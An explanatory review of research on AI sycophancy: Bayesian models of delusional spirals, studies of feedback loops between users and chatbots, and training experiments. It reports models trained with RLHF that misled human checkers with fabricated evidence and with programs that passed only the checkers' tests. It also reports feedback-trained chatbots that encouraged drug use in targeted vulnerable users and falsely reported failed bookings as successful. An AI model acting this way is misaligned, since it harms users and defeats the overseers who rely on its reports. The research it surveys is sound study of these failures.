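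2. The world produces two pieces of news, such as a study of vaccines and autism and a report of how a child reacted to a flu shot. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one item. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it chooses whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
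4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

The rule is easiest to follow in odds. An item suggesting danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. An item suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. A trusting user who starts at even odds and hears 11 more items suggesting danger than safety reaches odds of about 86 to 1 in favor of the falsehood that vaccines are dangerous. One more item suggesting danger raises the odds to about 130 to 1, a probability of just over 99%.

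Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point in the conversation. They chose a high threshold to represent the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

In each round, the bot chooses the item that would most strengthen the view she has just expressed. If she voices the opposite opinion in the next round, it supports that one just as readily. It has no preferred answer and never plans beyond the current reply, so any spiral is a by-product of how it chooses each reply.

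If the chatbot always flatters the user and can invent news, the probability that its next item supports a false claim equals the probability that the user voices that claim. Once she leans slightly toward believing it, the evidence she receives also tends to support it.

A bot that may report only true items has less freedom, but not as much less as one might expect. The chance that at least one of the two items supports the falsehood is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%, compared with 40% for an item picked at random. When she voices the true opinion, the bot can support it 84% of the time. If *p* is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next item supports it is therefore

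0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*).

This passes one half when *p* is about 71%. Below that point, the bot's true items tend to pull her back towards the truth, and above it they tend to carry her further away. A few unlucky early rounds can take her past 71%.

### Four simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations, each 100 rounds long, at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They paired two kinds of user with two kinds of bot. The trusting user assumes the bot always picks its item at random. The informed user knows exactly how a flattering bot works but not how often this one flatters. So she starts by treating every sycophancy rate π as equally likely, and learns about the bot and the vaccines together.

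| | Bot that can invent items | Bot limited to true items |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | Catastrophic spirals increase with π and reach 50% at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Around 1% or less; more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Also around 1% or less; more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 upwards |

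Even an impartial bot occasionally causes a spiral, because the news can by chance favour the falsehood for a long time. With these settings, the chance that items favouring the falsehood ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A bot that always flatters and can invent its evidence gives the trusting user no information about vaccines. She ends up sure of whichever view got ahead early, which is wrong half the time.

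A bot that hallucinates at random, inventing items without regard to what the user has said, also caused spirals. At every rate above zero, though, it caused fewer of them in trusting users than the flattering bot did. If all its items are random, each is like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance that 100 tosses ever put the falsehood 12 ahead is about 23%. The flattering bot more than doubles that chance because each shift in the user's belief affects what she says next, which affects what the bot tells her.

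Preventing hallucination helps the trusting user but doesn't fully protect her, because a bot can support a false belief with well-chosen true statements.

### Why a warning gives only partial protection

The informed user does far better because she discounts agreement. Suppose she knows that the bot can invent items and flatters half the time. It will support a claim of danger 80% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 70% of the time if they are safe, so its agreement should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. If it contradicts her, flattery can't be the explanation, and the item should shift her odds toward safety by the full factor of 1.5.

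If the bot always flatters, it agrees whatever the truth is, so its agreement carries no information. The user soon notices, because she starts at 50% and voices both opinions in the early rounds, and the bot agrees with both. She concludes that it is useless as a source and stays near 50%. A moderate flatterer is more dangerous because it sometimes contradicts her, which she reasonably takes as a sign that its reports carry some information. If it then happens to agree with her for several rounds, she can mistake flattery for evidence.

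Limiting the bot to true items makes its flattery harder to detect. When the user voices the false view, 36% of the time the bot has no true item to support it and has to contradict her, much as an impartial bot would. In these simulations, informed users were more vulnerable to this bot than to the one that could invent things.

Calibration limits how often the informed user can go wrong. If she is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the beliefs she holds with 99% confidence will be false. So, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thinks possible, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. She can do worse than this at some rates only if she does better at others. But this protection depends on her understanding exactly how the bot chooses its items, and a real warning label would tell her much less than that.

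Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair reason not to dismiss small percentages, but these come from settings the researchers chose for plausibility and did not measure.

Economists had already shown that selective evidence can sway people even when they know it is selective. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate and must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

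Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which in this example is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Bayes' rule requires the judge's beliefs, averaged over all the possible results, to equal the 30% she started with (60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 30%). The prosecutor therefore can't make her overestimate guilt on average, but he can arrange the evidence so that her belief reaches the threshold for conviction as often as possible. The informed user is in a similar position to the judge, because she can respond rationally to selected evidence and still reach a false conclusion in a particular conversation.

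Unlike the prosecutor, the bot has no goal and only supports whatever the user has just said. It can also withhold one of the two items it sees, whereas the prosecutor must disclose whatever his investigation finds.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models a user's expectations of flattery more directly. Two users disagree about some quantity, and an AI gives each of them an estimate that it has shifted towards that user's own view by an amount β. Each user subtracts the shift she expects, β̂, and then gives the advice a weight *w*. The gap between their opinions, initially Δμ, changes on average by

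*w*[2(β − β̂) − Δμ].

If both people expect the right amount of flattery, the first term is zero and the advice brings them closer together. Suppose they start 10 points apart and expect no flattery. A shift of 3 points each still brings them closer, because 2 × 3 is less than 10, but a shift of 6 drives them further apart. In this model, the effect depends on how far the flattery exceeds what people expect. A chatbot that became more flattering after an update could therefore mislead users who had learned to discount the old version's flattery correctly.

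### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar result with a different model. Their user also states a hypothesis drawn from her current beliefs, but their bot produces an example of what she would expect to see if the hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most supportive item. She takes this example for an independent observation of the world.

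They prove that the average belief across many users doesn't change. In the vaccine model, for example, a user who is 70% sure of the falsehood hears an item supporting it with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, which raises her confidence to about 78%. The other 46% of the time, she hears an item against it, and her confidence drops to about 61%. Weighted by these probabilities, her average confidence is still exactly 70%.

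Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Batista and Griffiths show that someone who keeps receiving examples generated from one hypothesis becomes increasingly confident in it. Even if she draws a new hypothesis each round, as in the proof about averages, a long enough conversation leaves her almost certain of one answer or the other. The probability that she ends up almost certain of the falsehood equals her starting belief in it, here 70%. With an unbiased source, the same reasoning would eventually lead her to the truth, provided it was among the possibilities she was considering.

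In a test of the idea, 557 people tried a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people first think of a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. They also rated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100.

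The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each of five groups. If a participant guessed "goes up by two", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14. A third version showed random even numbers, a fourth was told to praise the participant's thinking, and the fifth ran the game with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
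|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant | 11.8% | Not given in the text |
| Confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm their ideas. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the unmodified chatbot. Most of the random-sequence group still failed to find it, but their large drop in confidence suggests that they generally realised their first idea was wrong.

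The results clearly supported the researchers' advance prediction about confidence. They had also predicted the difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming versions, but that difference, 8.4% against 14.1%, was small enough to be due to chance. Uneven dropout may also have distorted the comparison, as 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the confirming group.

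The group that received praise found the rule somewhat more often than the group with the unmodified chatbot. This difference may also be due to chance, but it gives no sign that praise kept people from finding the rule. The choice of examples is a better explanation, and it fits the theory, which does not include praise. Participants had little at stake, though, and Batista and Griffiths say it is unclear whether beliefs about politics or personal life would respond more or less strongly.

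### Influence in both directions

The users in these models have no psychological weaknesses, but Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, think such weaknesses are a large part of the problem. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, a user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it because training has made it agreeable and it adapts to the conversation so far. The user gives the validation too much weight because people favour evidence for what they already believe and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions. The strengthened suspicion then becomes part of the conversation the chatbot responds to.

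The researchers add a second loop through the user's social life. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may see less of other people and so lose the friends who might have questioned the belief. They expect people with psychosis, social anxiety or few social contacts to be most at risk.

They illustrated the first loop with 300 short simulated conversations about a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the worker, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. After controlling for each speaker's earlier paranoia, the coefficient was 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot.

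This is weak evidence about people because the users were simulated. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the loop was built in. They acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classic cases, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to a companion who doesn't have one, so treating the chatbot as the ill partner attributes psychosis to a program. This is a good objection to using the term as a diagnosis, but a weaker one to the idea of a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues say that a chatbot's "beliefs" are shorthand for a role it plays.

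Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. They used an AI model to label about 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, marking whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, though the effect fades over time. A version in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

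On average, the strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that a later one would endorse a delusion, and they raised the odds that a user's message would do so by a factor of about 1.5. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. These results are a problem for the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which the bot responds only to the user's latest opinion and doesn't tend to stay consistent with itself. A real chatbot might keep affirming a delusion after the user has begun to doubt it.

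These results don't prove that the chatbots caused anything. Something outside the conversation, such as a developing illness, could have affected what both the user and the chatbot said. Most of the users came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so they can't represent users in general.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier work, including the model by Chandra and colleagues, explains the move from doubt to delusion by heuristic arguments and case studies. They propose an equation for it instead. If *L* is the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the delusion, then in the simplest case it changes at the rate

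*aL* − 2*r* sinh(*L*).

The first term is the feedback, which pushes belief away from 50%, and the second is the user's own tendency to return there. sinh(*L*) is close to *L* when *L* is small but grows much faster when *L* is large. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. If *a* is less than 2*r*, belief returns to 50%. If *a* is greater than 2*r*, even a slight leaning grows until belief settles at high confidence on one side or the other.

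With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, for example, it settles at about 90%. Ghosh and colleagues then add outside evidence to the model as a steady push in the other direction. With these numbers, a push stronger than about 0.9 reverses a deluded user's belief. A weaker one makes her slightly less sure, so a small amount of contrary evidence could appear to have no effect.

The equation precisely defines being trapped in a belief, but nobody has measured *a* or *r* in a real person. It also treats an informed user as someone whose love of flattery is close to zero, which removes the feedback by definition. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model can still spiral, even though she has no love of flattery either.

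### What the models leave out

In the vaccine model, the bot is the user's only source of information. If the bot always flatters and can invent things, its evidence tends to move her further from the truth once she is more than 50% sure of the falsehood. If she also got one honest item from elsewhere for each of the bot's, that threshold would rise to 60%. With five, the evidence would not tend to mislead her, however sure she was. Friends, doctors and newspapers could therefore make a great difference, provided the user still consults them and gives them as much weight as the bot.

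The model also treats every item as new evidence. A real chatbot often repeats an argument in different words, and an ideal reasoner wouldn't count it twice. Real people might count it again, or they might get bored and stop listening.

The models also leave out emotion and motivated belief, and adding them could make the outcome worse. A user who wants the falsehood to be true might let each welcome item multiply her odds by the full 1.5 but let each unwelcome one divide them by only 1.2. She would then drift towards the falsehood even if the bot were perfectly impartial. So proving that flattery can mislead an ideal reasoner doesn't show that it is the main cause when a real person comes to believe something false. None of the equations has a term for warmth, so they can't show whether a caring tone adds to the effect of agreement.

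The way these mathematical models describe the chatbot may also need revising. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a language model defers to a user's false belief more because it gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence than because it seeks approval. They found that language models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, more so when the claims appear well supported, and still defer to the user when no approval is at stake.

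If that is right, a fixed sycophancy rate describes a chatbot poorly, because its deference would depend on the other evidence in the conversation. A loop could still form in which the chatbot treats the user's opinion as evidence and agrees, and the user then counts that agreement as a second, independent opinion.

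## Training experiments: how the behaviour arises without being asked for

The mathematical models assume a flattering chatbot and predict its effect on the user. Other researchers have studied how a chatbot comes to flatter. They train language models by ordinary methods, rewarding something that sounds harmless, such as correct answers, satisfied users or a friendly tone, and then check what else the models have learned.

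### Why exam-style grading rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors partly to the first stage of training and partly to the way developers grade models afterwards.

Some facts in the first stage's training text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that such facts lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof uses an imaginary test in which half the statements are true, half are random falsehoods, and the model's own probabilities are used to classify each one. If there are far more possible falsehoods than truths and the model is reasonably well calibrated, it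 will produce false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test. For people it has never read about, it can do no better than chance on the test, which means an error rate of 50%. Twice that is 100%, so nearly every birthday it gives for them will be wrong.

A related result implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

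Later training could teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests teach it to guess instead. A correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Over 100 questions where each guess has a 20% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points and states about 80 falsehoods. An otherwise identical model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0. The guesses also tend to be specific, because the tests give no credit for a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" to a question about a date.

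A penalty for errors reverses this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and the 20% guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points and the same guess scores −7. The model now does best by answering when it is more confident than the threshold and otherwise saying that it doesn't know.

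Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a passable reply containing a hallucination.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in released chatbots comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under both schemes and compare the results. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar questions or use the scores to choose between versions, though developers have strong commercial reasons to do both. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

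### Whether raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is usually blamed on preference training. The main early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues, whose paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied models now several generations old. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from which people had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then used these features to predict people's choices, and was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen.

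Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with one reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected them. When the correction was a bare statement, the reward model scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

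Training against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies made two kinds of sycophancy less common. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so something earlier must have contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreement is often correct, so a rater who prefers an agreeable reply may be recognising a good answer. They used an AI model to grade replies in three collections of human preferences. In the data that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where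 visitors compare two chatbots, and only 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. But when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's visitors still favoured the more agreeable reply, by 23.4 points, while the annotators in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if most users in the data are right, a model may learn that agreement earns reward and also agree with users who are wrong.

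### Flattery before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, directly tested the suspicion about earlier stages. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because copies from each stage of training are publicly available. One set of tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another whether it sided with the user's opinions, and a third social sycophancy. The third included posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The scores below are for social sycophancy, in per cent.

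| Model | After text prediction | After example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example replies. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Raters' liking for agreement can't easily explain OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, because it came after preference training, when the developers rewarded answers that could be checked automatically.

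The result weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery, but people's preferences may still have contributed. Many of the example replies were written by larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models could have picked up raters' tastes indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that larger models may behave differently.

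The kind of preference training matters too. These three models learned from ready-made comparisons between replies, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out its own replies, so it has more chances to find any weakness in the raters' judgement.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then measured how well people could judge the models' output. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle.

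The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the human checkers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

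In the main study, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience checked the answers. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Checkers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that checkers accepted |
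|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first row, the checkers ended up doing worse than chance.

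After this training, the wrong answers were harder to catch. Before it, the reading model sometimes invented nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its evidence, such as made-up statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the checkers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same puzzle had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the checker's first test.

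Two further results suggest that the flawed reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often. The checkers also spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they hadn't become lazy.

The definitions of manipulation left open whether a reply wins approval because it is pleasant or because it convinces the rater of something false. Here, replies often won approval by convincing the rater of something false. The misleading arguments existed partly because they got round people's judgment, which is the condition Pepp and colleagues proposed. They weren't sycophantic, since the checkers hadn't expressed an opinion for the model to agree with.

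The time limits mattered because nobody could read the whole passage carefully in three minutes. With an hour each, the checkers would surely have caught more errors. But few people spend an hour checking a chatbot's answer, and the man on warfarin had no passage to check his answer against.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly spotted faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs in this study, the detector did little better than chance, so methods that catch deliberately trained deception may miss deception that nobody intended.

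### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Developers can train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, who reveal far more about themselves to the model than paid raters, who usually reveal nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on such feedback could lead to, using other language models to play the users. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the resulting ratings.

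The experiments placed simulated users in four settings. In the first, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs, and approved when it did. In the second, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed in a way they couldn't see. In the third, they wanted advice about trying something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views.

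Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant said that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The advice chatbot left out the dangers of whatever the user was considering. The political chatbot came to agree strongly with users' opinions, even extreme ones.

Realistically, not every therapy user would reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. Encouraging everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so a model earned the most reward if it could tell the two groups apart. It did so using background information about each user, which contained hints that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.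 The targeting still appeared when the researchers replaced these hints with other differences between the groups.

A model that treats people differently according to their weaknesses may only have learned to respond to certain cues in a certain way, even though it looks as though it is planning. Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before replying, and found that this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They did not take this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its reply.

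The harmful behaviour was hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce it, even when that data made up 75% of the training material, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the model then more often discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to notice. The trained models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

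These experiments show what can happen if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users reacted. They themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. Testing the idea on real people would have meant repeatedly giving them a chatbot that might encourage them to take drugs.

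### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI gave users' feedback a larger part in training a new version of GPT-4o for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It began releasing this version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

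OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, said that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

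According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that the user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

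Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and said it would let problems of this kind block a launch.

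The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the replies. If they liked flattery, more of it would have looked like progress in both training and the trial.

OpenAI didn't want this result, since its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy. But the company said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it released the update without a test for it, which is close to recklessness in Marcia Baron's sense.

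The episode is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, within days, in what it called an early assessment. Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the new reward, so the thumbs-up signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. This raised the models' rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

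### Training a model to be warm

In all these cases, developers or researchers rewarded answers for being right or for pleasing somebody. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instead changed only the style of the examples that a model learned from. Their Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature*.

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts, and compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models of different sizes, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

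The researchers measured warmth by using an older language model to calculate how much more likely a reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models' replies warmer than the originals'. Most of the change came in the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version.

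Both versions answered 500 general-knowledge trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They also answered 500 medical exam questions, reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative.

The warm models made more mistakes in every collection. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and between collections, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the collection, so the relative increase was large, averaging about 60%.

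The study's summary gives a much larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, contains both this range and the 7.43-point average. Neither version explains how the two figures relate. All four collections had average increases below 10 points, so the range can't describe the typical effect on a plain question, and 7.43 is the better figure for that. The range probably describes the worse combinations of model and situation. In the published plots, the increase for GPT-4o stays in single figures, while for Qwen-32b it appears to exceed 20 points in some conditions.

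Ibrahim and colleagues also found that context mattered when they added personal remarks to the questions. In some versions, the user mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
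|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single remark, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. In the last row, the corresponding figure for plain questions was 6.8 points rather than 7.43 because it came from a separate calculation. The man with the bad back would belong in that row because he told the chatbot that he was frightened and what answer he hoped for.

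### Whether warmth itself was to blame

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether the training itself, rather than the warmth, had caused the errors. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

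The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but allowing for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. A developer who relied on the standard tests would probably have concluded that the warmer version was just as good.

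Ibrahim and colleagues also told three of the original models to be warm, without any new training. Accuracy often fell again, though by less and not as consistently. It fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. A company could therefore cause part of the problem just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

Some of the extra sycophancy may come from how the researchers defined warmth, which included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model trained to validate people might also validate their mistakes. This can't explain the extra errors on plain questions, where the user had expressed no view. The researchers acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Commercial developers can also reward accuracy at the same time as warmth, which this experiment didn't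 attempt.

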